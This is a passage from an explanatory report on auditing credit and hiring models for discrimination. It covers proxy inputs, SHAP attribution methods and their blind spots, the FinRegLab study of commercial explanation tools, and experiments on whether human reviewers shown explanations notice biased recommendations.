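The paper's evidence does not establish its conclusion that the default models discriminate by gender in a way that standard fairness tests miss. A score of 65% shows that the inputs contain some information about gender, but much less than the résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied. It does not show that the default models used this information, and their predictions were nearly equal for men and women on all three fairness measures in the study. A credit limit could also predict default for purely financial reasons. A more direct test would have been to add gender to the default models and check whether the effect of the credit limit changed.

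A low score is not conclusive either, because it is an average and, like correlation, can miss a proxy that reveals the group of only a few applicants. A second model that relied only on the credit union account would rank just 50.5% of pairs correctly. Auditors can look for such proxies by checking how often the second model is right about the applicants whose group it predicts most confidently.

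The auditor can also train a second model to predict the group from the audited model's score alone. If a good second model can't do this with plenty of data, the groups' scores are distributed much the same way, and no cut-off will produce a large gap between them. This second model has to be flexible too. In the example from Filippi and colleagues, both groups averaged 50 but one had more spread-out scores. A model that only checks whether higher scores are more common in one group could miss this difference, while a flexible one can learn that scores far from 50 in either direction are more common in the group with the wider spread. If the second model succeeds, the scores differ by group, which may be due to proxies or to differences in income and debts.

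To tell these explanations apart, the auditor can compare applicants who match on the inputs everyone accepts but whose other inputs suggest they belong to different groups. In the loan clerk example, applicants with equal salaries pay 7.4% or 8.6% depending on their zip code, which shows that the model uses more than salary. The auditor then asks whether zip code has any predictive value apart from race.

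### Inferring race or finding better patterns

A more flexible model can widen a gap between groups without inferring anyone's group. Suppose applicants with both low savings and irregular income default 20% of the time, whatever their race, but a simple scorecard predicts only 14% because it scores each risk separately and adds the results. A tree ensemble would correct the figure to 20%. If Black applicants have this combination more often, their average score gets worse, even though the model gives applicants with the same finances the same score.

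Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, call this effect flexibility and distinguish it from triangulation, in which a model infers an excluded characteristic such as race from the other inputs. They used US mortgage data to predict default with traditional and machine learning models, with and without race as an input. A traditional model that is given race doesn't have to infer it, so the change from adding race shows roughly how much triangulation could matter. Any further change after switching to machine learning comes from flexibility.

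"Predictably Unequal?" found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch from logistic regression to machine learning. The wider disparities in interest rates came mainly from the new model's flexibility in relating the inputs to default, rather than from its ability to infer race. These two causes can't be fully separated, because race may interact with other inputs in ways that only a flexible model can capture. Still, the result suggests that removing every proxy would have left most of the added disparity in place. A lender in this position can reasonably deny that its model has reconstructed race, but it still has to justify the gap under the disparate impact standard.

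### Cues in anonymised résumés

A résumé has no fixed list of inputs to check, so auditors add or remove whole sections. Tan and colleagues collected 100 job adverts in Singapore, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and generated a résumé for each. They made 40 versions of every résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The versions represented men and women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and White). One Malay man's version mentioned silat, a martial art, and volunteering at a mosque, while one Chinese woman's mentioned pottery and an art club. Including the originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

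The researchers asked language models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, then repeated the test with parts of the added section removed. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it.

| Information left in | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added section | 0.13 | 0.47 |
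| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity, but it takes several cues together to reveal gender. The researchers restored the sections in a fixed order, so the table does not show how much hobbies would reveal alone. With the whole section visible, 32 volunteers scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender, so deleting names does not hide much from recruiters either.

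To see whether models used the information, the researchers tested four models on 98 of the jobs, using résumés that differed from the original only in the line listing languages. The version with Chinese languages had the highest average win rate with all four models. The gap between the highest and lowest average win rates ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini.

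This is good evidence that the models responded to the languages, but it is less clear why. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could be useful in many jobs whose adverts do not mention it. The researchers argue that job relevance is unlikely to explain the full pattern, since Chinese candidates did best in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. That makes a hobby such as robotics a less likely explanation, but a language can be useful in all three kinds of occupation. The researchers also chose recognisable stereotypes as cues, and most real résumés probably reveal less.

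Some words reveal the group so directly that they can dominate this kind of test. German job titles, for example, often show a person's gender, as in *Kaufmann* (male merchant) and *Kauffrau* (female merchant). *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) removed names and replaced such words with neutral forms before testing what classifiers could still infer from German résumés written by language models. Without this step, a high score could reflect only gendered wording that an employer could easily remove. If the employer's tool reads the original wording, the auditor should test that wording too.

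### Keeping, altering or removing a flagged input

A lender or employer has three options for a flagged input. Keeping it preserves accuracy and is easiest to defend if the input is obviously connected to the outcome and predicts it equally well within each group. Lenders keep credit scores on this basis, although average scores differ between groups. However, any gap the input causes remains, and a court or regulator may reject the justification.

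Removing the input is simple to explain but can make the model less accurate. Black and colleagues heard in interviews that many lenders' teams would accept almost no loss of performance to reduce a disparity. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

Removing an input may also do little to reduce the gap. Most interviewees said their firms mainly looked for fairer models by dropping one input at a time and retraining, which works badly when several inputs carry the same information. In the earlier example, five inputs, each as closely tied to race as the zip code, together preserved 74% of the clerk's gap. Dropping any one of them still leaves 69% of the gap, so a lender testing them in turn could conclude that none matters.

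Altering the input is a compromise. A lender could cap credit history at ten years, for example, so that its length no longer distinguishes a 45-year-old from a 65-year-old. But a short history would still suggest youth, and the lender would lose any useful distinction between ten years of history and thirty.

Sharma proposes a more elaborate alteration that uses a second model to add a correction to each applicant's value. This model learns the correction using group labels, but then calculates it only from the applicant's other inputs, so the lender can score applications without knowing anyone's group. Sharma tried this on Californian census data, using education to help predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Of the people without a high-school diploma, 29% were in the category "some other race", compared with 12% of everyone. This difference was just enough for education to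 count as a proxy with B = 3, but would have fallen well short with B = 19.

Removing education reduced the percentage of pairs that the income model ranked correctly from 89.6% to 88.7%. One version of the correction lowered the category's largest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that would have been lost by removing education. Random noise strong enough to lower the share to 20% eliminated the benefit of having education in the model.

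These results look better than they are because the income model receives both the corrected value and the other inputs used to calculate the correction. A flexible model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value, so the inputs as a whole reveal as much about the group as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with single proxies, and that the legality of using group labels during development is unsettled. A lender that alters an input this way should train a new model to predict the group from the full set of inputs, and compare outcomes by group again, before claiming that the change reduced discrimination. Capping is cruder, but it does remove information, since nobody can recover the missing years from the capped value alone.

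Employers can usually delete hobbies and club memberships with little loss of accuracy. Languages are harder to delete because some jobs need them, but an employer could show the model only the languages that the advert asks for. This would not affect the assessment of a stated requirement. Parasurama and Sedoc found that deleting every trace of gender from the text reduces accuracy far more. They also tried a standard technique for removing gender from the numerical representations of words, but it did not hide gender effectively.

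## Why feature attributions can look clean when outcomes are unequal

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. It can describe the model's arithmetic correctly without showing that the model approves one group far less often than another. The gap in approval rates depends on both who applies and how the model works, and an attribution calculated without group labels covers only how the model works.

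### What lenders and employers use attributions for

*Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, describes three uses of explanation methods in lending. Lenders use them to find the reasons they must give for refusing credit, to identify the inputs that contribute most to gaps between groups, and to check that a model relies on sensible relationships that will hold up when the economy changes.

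A lender can find the reasons for a refusal by calculating the attributions for one applicant's score, picking the inputs that lowered it most, and translating them into phrases such as "too many recent missed payments". In hiring, attributions are mainly useful for debugging. They are good at exposing an input that has a large effect but should not be in the model. If Amazon's developers had seen that the word "women's" lowered a résumé's rating, they would have known at once that something was wrong.

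### How SHAP divides up a score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models and called the result SHAP. The method starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant, and then reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. Because the change can depend on what is already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

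φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a model predicts a 4% chance of default for applicants with good savings and a regular income, 6% if only their savings are low, 10% if only their income is irregular, and 20% if they have both problems. Each problem affects half of all applicants, independently, so the average prediction is 10%. For an applicant with both problems, revealing the low savings first raises the expected prediction from 10% to 13%, and revealing the irregular income then raises it to 20%. In the other order, income raises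 it from 10% to 15% and savings raise it to 20%. The attribution to savings is therefore the average of 3 and 5 points, which is 4, and the attribution to income is the average of 7 and 5, which is 6. They add up to the 10-point difference between this applicant's prediction and the average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the credit that meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves open how to define v, and therefore how to fill in the inputs that are still unknown.

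For a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the formula becomes much simpler if the inputs are independent:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If a model awards 2 points per year of experience and the average applicant has five years, an applicant with seven years gets an attribution of +4 for experience. The average covers all applicants together, and the calculation doesn't use race or sex unless the model takes them as inputs.

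### One model, two populations

A hypothetical model adds up ten yes-or-no inputs, counting each "yes" as one point, and approves anyone with six points or more. It scores two populations, each split equally between group A and group B. In population 1, each input is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the inputs are independent within each group. In population 2, each input is "yes" for 50% of each group.

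If p is the chance of a "yes", the chance of approval is

P(approved) = Σ from k = 6 to 10 of C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten inputs are "yes". The results are very different:

| | Population 1, group A | Population 1, group B | Population 2, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" on each input | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Share approved | 63.3% | 16.6% | 37.7% |
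| Impact ratio | – | 0.26 | 1 |
| Size of every attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the formula for linear models. In both populations, half of applicants have a "yes" on each input, so the average is 0.5. Every weight is 1, so a "yes" gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5 and a "no" gets 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5. An applicant with seven yeses has seven attributions of +0.5 and three of −0.5. They add up to 2, the difference between that applicant's score of 7 and the average score of 5. An applicant with the same answers would get the same explanation in either group and either population. The usual summary chart, which shows the average size of each input's attributions, would have ten bars of height 0.5 for both populations.

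An auditor therefore can't use the attributions alone to distinguish a population with an impact ratio of 0.26 from one with a ratio of 1. The attributions are accurate, since the model applies the same rule to everybody. The gap arises because the groups differ modestly on ten inputs, and every difference favors the same group. No single input looks like a strong proxy for group membership either, because only 60% of the people with a "yes" belong to group A. Whether the gap is justified depends on what the ten inputs measure and how well they predict repayment or job performance, which the attributions don't show.

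An auditor who has the model but no data on its applicants can still test it on made-up applicants. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) mentions this approach as "discrimination stress testing", in which regulators run a model on hypothetical populations before a lender uses it. Here, the test would show that small differences between groups produce a large gap in approvals, but not which hypothetical population resembles the real one.

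### How correlated inputs share credit

To calculate v, SHAP has to fill in the inputs that are not yet known. The interventional approach draws them from all applicants, while the observational approach draws them only from applicants who match the known inputs. The two approaches give the same answer if the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data.

The loan clerk example shows how the interventional and observational approaches differ. The model without race lowers the interest rate by 0.6 points in wealthy zip codes and raises it by 0.6 elsewhere, and 80% of White applicants live in wealthy zip codes. Suppose an auditor adds race to the inputs being explained, even though the model does not use it, and looks at a White applicant in a wealthy zip code. Under the interventional approach, the zip code gets −0.6 and race gets 0. Under the observational approach, the result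 depends on which input is revealed first. Revealing race first lowers the expected rate by 0.36 points, because a White applicant probably lives in a wealthy zip code, and revealing the zip code then lowers it by another 0.24. If the zip code comes first, it gets the full −0.6 and race gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.18 for race and −0.42 for the zip code.

The observational approach can also shift credit from race to the zip code. The original clerk used race and ignored the zip code. For the same applicant, the interventional approach gives race −1 and the zip code 0, while the observational approach gives race −0.7 and the zip code −0.3. Someone reading the observational figures would underestimate how much the clerk relied on race.

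Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. Their mortality model did not use body mass index, but the observational approach still gave it credit because it correlated with inputs the model did use. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on an excluded attribute, though they note that a correlation analysis could too. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) instead treats credit for an unused input as misleading. In an audit, such credit is at most a hint of indirect reliance, because race would get the same −0.18 if zip code affected the rate for a reason unrelated to race.

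The interventional approach, however, can create impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years of borrowing, when it fills in age and credit history separately. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where some of the combinations used to calculate the attributions lie far from any training data. The model's output for such combinations is extrapolation, which makes the attributions less reliable.

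Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and observational attributions depends on the purpose. To explain a refusal, they recommend the interventional approach because it credits only inputs the model uses. They tested this on a model of defaults at LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, reset up to ten of them to the average, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This was to be expected, because for a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change that resetting the input produces. Still, the test confirms that observational attributions are a poor guide to what would change this model's decision.

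The observational approach would not reveal the group difference in the ten-input example either. In population 1, a "yes" on one input makes a "yes" on the others slightly more likely, because it suggests that the applicant is in group A. For an applicant with six yeses, each "yes" gets an attribution of about +0.57 and each "no" about −0.61, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. An auditor might notice that the inputs are related, but could not tell without group labels that the relationship was connected to the groups.

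Correlation also makes attributions smaller and less stable. When zip code is the only proxy in the clerk's model, its attribution is 0.6. When the model uses five proxies, each has an attribution of about 0.25, although together they preserve more of the clerk's gap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers pairs of inputs so similar that a trained model could rely on either. In its lending example, zip code is the third most important input in one model, but retraining from a different random start could move it to eighth and income to third. For such pairs, the paper proves that two audits of separately trained models disagree about half the time on whether the model relies on the proxy. It recommends training many models and combining their attributions.

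That advice suits a developer who wants to know what a training process tends to produce. It is less relevant to an applicant whom a particular model rejected. If that model relies on zip code, it is no defence that a retrained version might have used income instead.

### Small attributions beside large gaps

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a tool that trains a small neural network on a dataset and tests it for bias. On the Adult census data, the network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Race was an input, but its average attribution was only 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, 0.690 for age and 0.688 for marital status. Yet the selection ratio between racial groups was 0.564, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

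They conclude that race probably affected the predictions through correlated proxies, which is plausible but not the only explanation. Education and marital status may predict income well within each racial group, in which case the network would produce a gap without using them as substitutes for race. The ratio also comes from 500 test cases, and the tool divides every attribute into two groups, which is crude for race. Still, the result is a clear reason not to treat a tiny attribution for race as evidence of equal outcomes.

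*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) found a similar mismatch in US mortgage data. It trained a model to predict refusals from race, finances and other characteristics, and SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. A causal analysis of the same data estimated that race had a direct effect of 1.9 points and a further effect of 6.1 points through inputs such as credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. SHAP attributes those 6.1 points to the financial inputs, where they are mixed with ordinary differences in risk. The SHAP figure describes only how one model uses the race column. The causal analysis estimates how race affects refusals, but its figures would change under different assumptions about which variables affect which.

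Averaging can also hide an input that strongly affects the scores of a few people. In the earlier example of the community credit union, 100 of 100,000 applicants had an account there. If a model took 3 points off their scores, enough to reject them all, the average size of that input's attributions would be only 0.006 points, because the attribution is close to zero for everyone else. An auditor should look at the largest attributions for each input as well as the average.

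Feature attributions can also look suspect when outcomes are similar across groups. Navya and colleagues found that marital status was the most influential personal detail in their models of credit card default, although the models' predictions were nearly equal for men and women. That influence might itself be a concern, since marital status is a protected attribute in US credit law, but it is not evidence of a gap between the sexes.

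All of these mismatches can arise without intent to deceive. But the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) notes that a model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look clean.

### What group labels add

Attributions become much more useful when the auditor knows or can estimate each applicant's group. The simplest step is to average each input's attributions within each group and subtract group B's average from group A's. In population 1, the average attribution for each input is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 in group A and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in group B, a difference of 0.2. The ten differences add up to 2, the gap between the groups' average scores of 6 and 4. In population 2 every difference is zero, so the auditor can now tell the two populations apart.

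In the loan clerk example, the zip code's attribution averages −0.36 for White applicants and +0.36 for everyone else. That difference of 0.72 points is the entire gap that remained after the developer deleted race. Salary contributes nothing to the gap because it does not differ by race in the example. This result is useful to an auditor, who can now ask the lender to justify using zip code.

The 0.2 per input is a share of the gap in scores, which is the output the auditor chose to explain. If the auditor explains the yes-or-no decision instead, each input accounts for a tenth of the 46.7-point gap in approval rates, or about 4.7 points, because the ten inputs play identical roles. With real inputs, the two breakdowns can rank the inputs differently, and the one for approvals is closer to what applicants experience.

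However, comparing averages can miss gaps between groups. In Filippi and colleagues' example, the groups' scores differed only in spread, so the average attributions would add up to the same total for each group.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing the whole distribution of attributions instead. The auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from that person's attributions. If it can do no better than chance, the attributions are independent of group, which Mougan Navarro calls equal treatment. Given one random person from each group, the best such model would correctly tell which person belongs to which group about 81% of the time in population 1 and 50% of the time in population 2. An auditor can use either kind of SHAP value for this, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches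 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two on four prediction tasks from US census data.

This test is stricter than comparing scores. If the attributions are independent of group, the scores must be too, because the attributions add up to the score. But scores can be independent of group even when attributions are not. Suppose everyone in group A earns a point for work experience and everyone in group B earns a point for a degree. All the scores are equal, but you can tell each person's group from their attributions. Popoola and Sheppard would call a model procedurally biased if it assessed otherwise identical people differently because of their group. This example does not show such bias, because the groups have different qualifications and the same rule gives a point for either.

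The test also measures whether attributions reveal the group, not how large the gap between groups is. If a model gives a tiny weight to an input that closely tracks race, the attributions for that input will be tiny but will still track race, and a flexible second model will detect the pattern. The auditor therefore needs the size of the gap as well as the test result.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tests individual decisions by separating the inputs into likely proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changing only the proxies to see whether the decision changes. The paper found that attribution size alone did not identify which decisions bias had changed. This makes sense because a large attribution may not matter to an applicant far above the cut-off, while a small one can decide the outcome for someone close to it. The method depends on sorting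 the inputs correctly.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations calculated after training cannot certify that a model is fair, whatever metric the auditor applies to them. They are right if "certify" means prove without further assumptions. But once an auditor has measured a gap in outcomes, averaging attributions by group is a quick way to find possible sources of it.

### Explanations that include background knowledge

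Another kind of explanation, called an abductive explanation, lists facts about an applicant that guarantee the same decision for anyone who shares them, whatever their other details. The list is minimal, so removing any fact would break the guarantee. In the ten-input example, any six of an approved applicant's yeses form such a list.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, add background knowledge about which combinations of facts occur among real people. Their example comes from a public dataset of German loan applicants. The model rates Yahya, a male applicant, as a good credit risk, and the explanation consists of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. Gender is not on the list, but the explanation fits only men, because it includes the facts that Yahya is single and borrowing to buy a car,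 and every such applicant in the dataset is a man.

Under their definition, an explanation involves proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute. A decision is biased if every explanation for it either includes the protected attribute or involves proxy discrimination. The definition of bias covers every explanation because a decision often has several, and one may fit both men and women.

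When other features serve as an exact proxy for a protected attribute such as gender, two models can provably make the same decision about every real person even though only one uses the attribute itself. A test that changes only the recorded gender would flag that model but not the other. This is a strong argument against judging a model solely by whether the protected attribute appears in its explanations.

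The method is less convincing as a practical test. The background rule must hold without exception, so a single unmarried woman with a car loan would break it, and the test would no longer flag Yahya's explanation. The rule may also hold only because the dataset is too small to include such a woman. The definition also excludes strong but imperfect proxies. In population 1, about 92% of the people who have any particular six yeses belong to group A, but the explanation would pass because some members of group B have them too. An explanation that fits only men also doesn't show that women are worse off, because women may qualify through other combinations of facts.

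### The FinRegLab study of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, provides the best evidence on how well explanation tools work in lending. It used US credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card within two years. The researchers estimated race with BISG and compared Black and Hispanic applicants, treated as one minority group, with non-Hispanic White applicants.

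The researchers built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used all 652. Participating companies contributed six more models. The ten models' impact ratios ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 when cut-offs were set for an expected default rate of 5% among approved applicants. The researchers think lenders' real models would have smaller gaps, because lenders test and revise them more.

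Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one applicant, and permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one input's values are shuffled. For the first fair-lending task, six of the companies and the researchers, using the open-source tools, named the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between groups.

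Nobody knew which inputs actually drove the gap, so the researchers tested the lists indirectly. They reweighted the applicants so that a listed input had the same distribution in both groups, and measured how much the impact ratio rose. If late payments drive the gap, for example, it should shrink among applicants with similar late payments. They then compared this rise with the rise from reweighting on randomly chosen inputs. The table groups the 11 sets of answers by method.

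| Information the tool used | Sets of answers | How often its inputs beat random ones | Rise in ratio, one input | Rise in ratio, top three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and link to group | 6 | 98% | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| LIME or permutation importance, and link to group | 2 | 88% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| No measure of importance to the model | 3 | 19% | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The third column covers tests of one input at a time. The tools that combined an input's importance to the model with its relationship to race clearly worked, and it made little difference whether they used SHAP. Two of the six SHAP tools only compared average attributions by group, as in the ten-input example. The three tools in the last row did much worse. One looked for the inputs that best predicted race without checking whether the lending model relied on them, and the other two altered or removed extreme values of one input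 at a time.

A second test gave weaker results. The researchers changed all ten named inputs in the direction that should help minority applicants and left the others alone. About 70% of the lists reduced the standardised mean difference. The impact ratio improved for about 60% of the lists with the two simpler models, but for only 14% with the larger neural network and 4% with the XGBoost model. Reweighting also shifts whatever is correlated with the named input, while this test does not. "Late payments drive the gap" is therefore safer to read as a statement about a cluster of related inputs than about one column of data.

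The tools often identified different inputs. Pairs of SHAP-based tools shared an average of 5.5 of their ten inputs on the simple models, but only 2.1 on the complex ones. The tools that did best in the tests shared nearly six even on the complex models. Much of the difference came from near-duplicate inputs, such as late payments of 30, 60 and 90 days, and shrank when the researchers grouped similar inputs.

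The same problem affects refusal letters. In a separate task, the tools listed four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals. The lists from SHAP-based tools had an average of 2.4 reasons in common for the logistic regression but only 1.3 for the complex models. Two lenders with the same complex model and applicant could give mostly different reasons, depending on the tool they used.

### Dropping inputs or searching for another model

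A lender that knows which inputs drive a gap will naturally think of dropping them. Blattner and Spiess tested whether this produces a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. Two companies recommended inputs to drop, and the researchers retrained the models without them. Another recommendation was to give some applicants more weight in the training data.

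Three other approaches used automated searches. The researchers trained a model to reduce both its prediction errors and the gap between groups, and varied the weight on each to produce a range of models. A company combined this method with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the disparities in each successive version and feeds the results back into training. The third approach tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using group labels, leaving someone else to compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness.

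For the XGBoost model, one of the two recommendations to drop inputs reduced the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without reducing the gap. Reweighting changed almost nothing. The automated searches did much better. With a cut-off at a 20% predicted chance of default, the starting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of White applicants. The fairest model from each search raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and the White approval rate by 2, 0 and 8 points, respectively. This raised the impact ratio from about 0.72 to between 0.83 and 0.88.

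Dropping inputs probably fails because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information, as happened with the clerk's five proxies. An automated search can adjust hundreds of weights slightly instead of setting a few to zero.

The exceptions included the logistic regression, where dropping inputs sometimes improved both accuracy and fairness, though partly because the researchers replaced the dropped inputs with new ones. One company's model also had a much better impact ratio after its developers dropped inputs, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers used the standardised mean difference instead.

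The automated searches typically raised the impact ratio by about 0.10, but the share of defaulter-repayer pairs that the models ranked correctly also fell by about 2.5 percentage points. For the fairest models, the rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants, where the borrower later defaulted, rose by 7 to 16 points. Those loans can harm the borrowers as well as the lender, so the fairest model is not necessarily the best choice.

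The improvements lasted when the researchers tested the models on new applicants, 28% of whom were from the minority group instead of about 20%. Two companies also repeated their searches on the new data without being given its group labels. They found models with similar gaps, but the share of correctly ranked pairs fell by a further 1 to 2 percentage points.

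## Whether reviewers shown an explanation notice the bias

Lenders and employers often have a person review a model's recommendations, hoping that an explanation will help the reviewer catch unfair ones. But reviewers see one applicant at a time, and a gap between groups appears only across many applicants. In experiments, explanations helped people notice bias when the model visibly used gender, but not when it used a proxy for it. Even people who noticed the bias often followed the biased recommendations.

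### An experiment with a biased lending model

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 members of the US public to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants came from the records of Prosper, a micro-lending website. Participants saw the size and purpose of each loan, the applicant's state, occupation and employment status, and a model's prediction.

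The researchers built bias into the data by assigning each borrower a gender so that 60% of the men had repaid on time, but only 40% of the women. One model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's college, so that attending a women's college served as a proxy for being a woman. All the colleges had similar rankings, to keep prestige from affecting the results.

The researchers also showed 206 of the participants a chart explaining the prediction, with a bar for each input the participants could see. Blue bars marked inputs that pushed the prediction towards repaying on time, and red bars marked those that pushed it towards repaying late.

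In each of two phases, participants judged ten applicants, five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. Nobody could reliably detect bias from a difference of one applicant, so participants had to notice it from the inputs or the explanation.

The researchers did not mention fairness until the first phase ended. Before the second phase, they told every participant that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the college groups also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code and race as the example. After each phase, participants rated the model's fairness between genders from 1 to 5 and could tick unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it.

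### Noticing the bias and acting on it

The table shows how explanations and disclosures changed participants' perceptions and decisions. The "explanation added" rows compare people who saw explanations in the first phase with people who did not. The other rows compare the same people before and after a disclosure. Asterisks mark changes that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

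| Model's input and what changed | Fairness rating | Ticked unfairness (points) | Women approved (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: explanation added | −0.89* | +33* | −13* | −0.13* |
| Gender: bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.29 | +10 | +6 | +0.09 |
| Gender: bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.01 | +7 | +8* | +0.09 |
| College: explanation added | +0.11 | −3 | −7* | −0.10* |
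| College: bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.21 | +4 | +3 | +0.04 |
| College: bias and link to gender disclosed, no explanation | −0.42* | +16* | +8 | +0.06 |
| College: bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.43* | +3 | +7* | +0.10* |
| College: bias and link to gender disclosed, with explanation | −0.66* | +22* | +10* | +0.16* |

When the model used gender, the explanation made people much more likely to recognise the unfairness, but it also lowered their approval rate for women by 13 percentage points. When the model used college, the explanation did not help people notice the bias, and it lowered the approval rate for women by 7 points. The approval rate for men did not change significantly in either case.

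Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. They judged colleges by their own standards when they saw no explanation, and one wrote of having "never heard of Kenyon College". When shown an explanation, some adopted the model's view and described women's colleges as bad and mixed ones as good.

Disclosing the bias without an explanation had no significant effect on decisions. Participants in the college condition improved most when they had an explanation and learned about both the bias and the link between college and gender. They rated the model as less fair and approved 10 percentage points more women.

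This improvement is less impressive because the explanation had already lowered approvals of women. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both an explanation and the disclosures with people who had neither. Those with both were more likely to notice the bias, but their impact ratio was only 0.03 higher in the college condition and 0.01 higher in the gender condition, and neither difference was significant. The 95% confidence interval for the college result is about −0.04 to 0.10, so a modest benefit is possible, but the disclosures may mostly have undone the harm caused by the explanations.

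The scoring may also hide some resistance to the bias. The researchers counted "neutral" as agreement with the model, so a participant who distrusted a "late" prediction for a woman but would not commit to the opposite was scored as rejecting her. Many participants who recognised the college bias gave neutral answers or agreed with the model.

Explanations raised participants' accuracy by 4 points in the gender condition and 2 in the college condition, but this isn't evidence of better judgement. The researchers estimated each applicant's chance of repaying from data in which they had made women less likely to repay on time, so participants who followed the model's bias tended to score as more accurate.

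### Explanations that look relevant

An explanation that reveals the use of gender can also lead people to resist the model. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 members of the public read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The model's recommendation was wrong for six biographies, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

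A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two models that used different words but made identical recommendations for these biographies. The job-related explanations therefore looked less biased, even though the recommendations contained the same errors.

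Participants rated the model's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study, that they also overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words. But they were no better at spotting its mistakes. They classified 59.5% of the biographies correctly without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. The model alone would have classified 57% correctly.

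The gendered words did make the errors more equal. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men professors. The gap grew with job-related words but fell from 19 points to 10 with gendered words, partly because participants then mistook more men for teachers.

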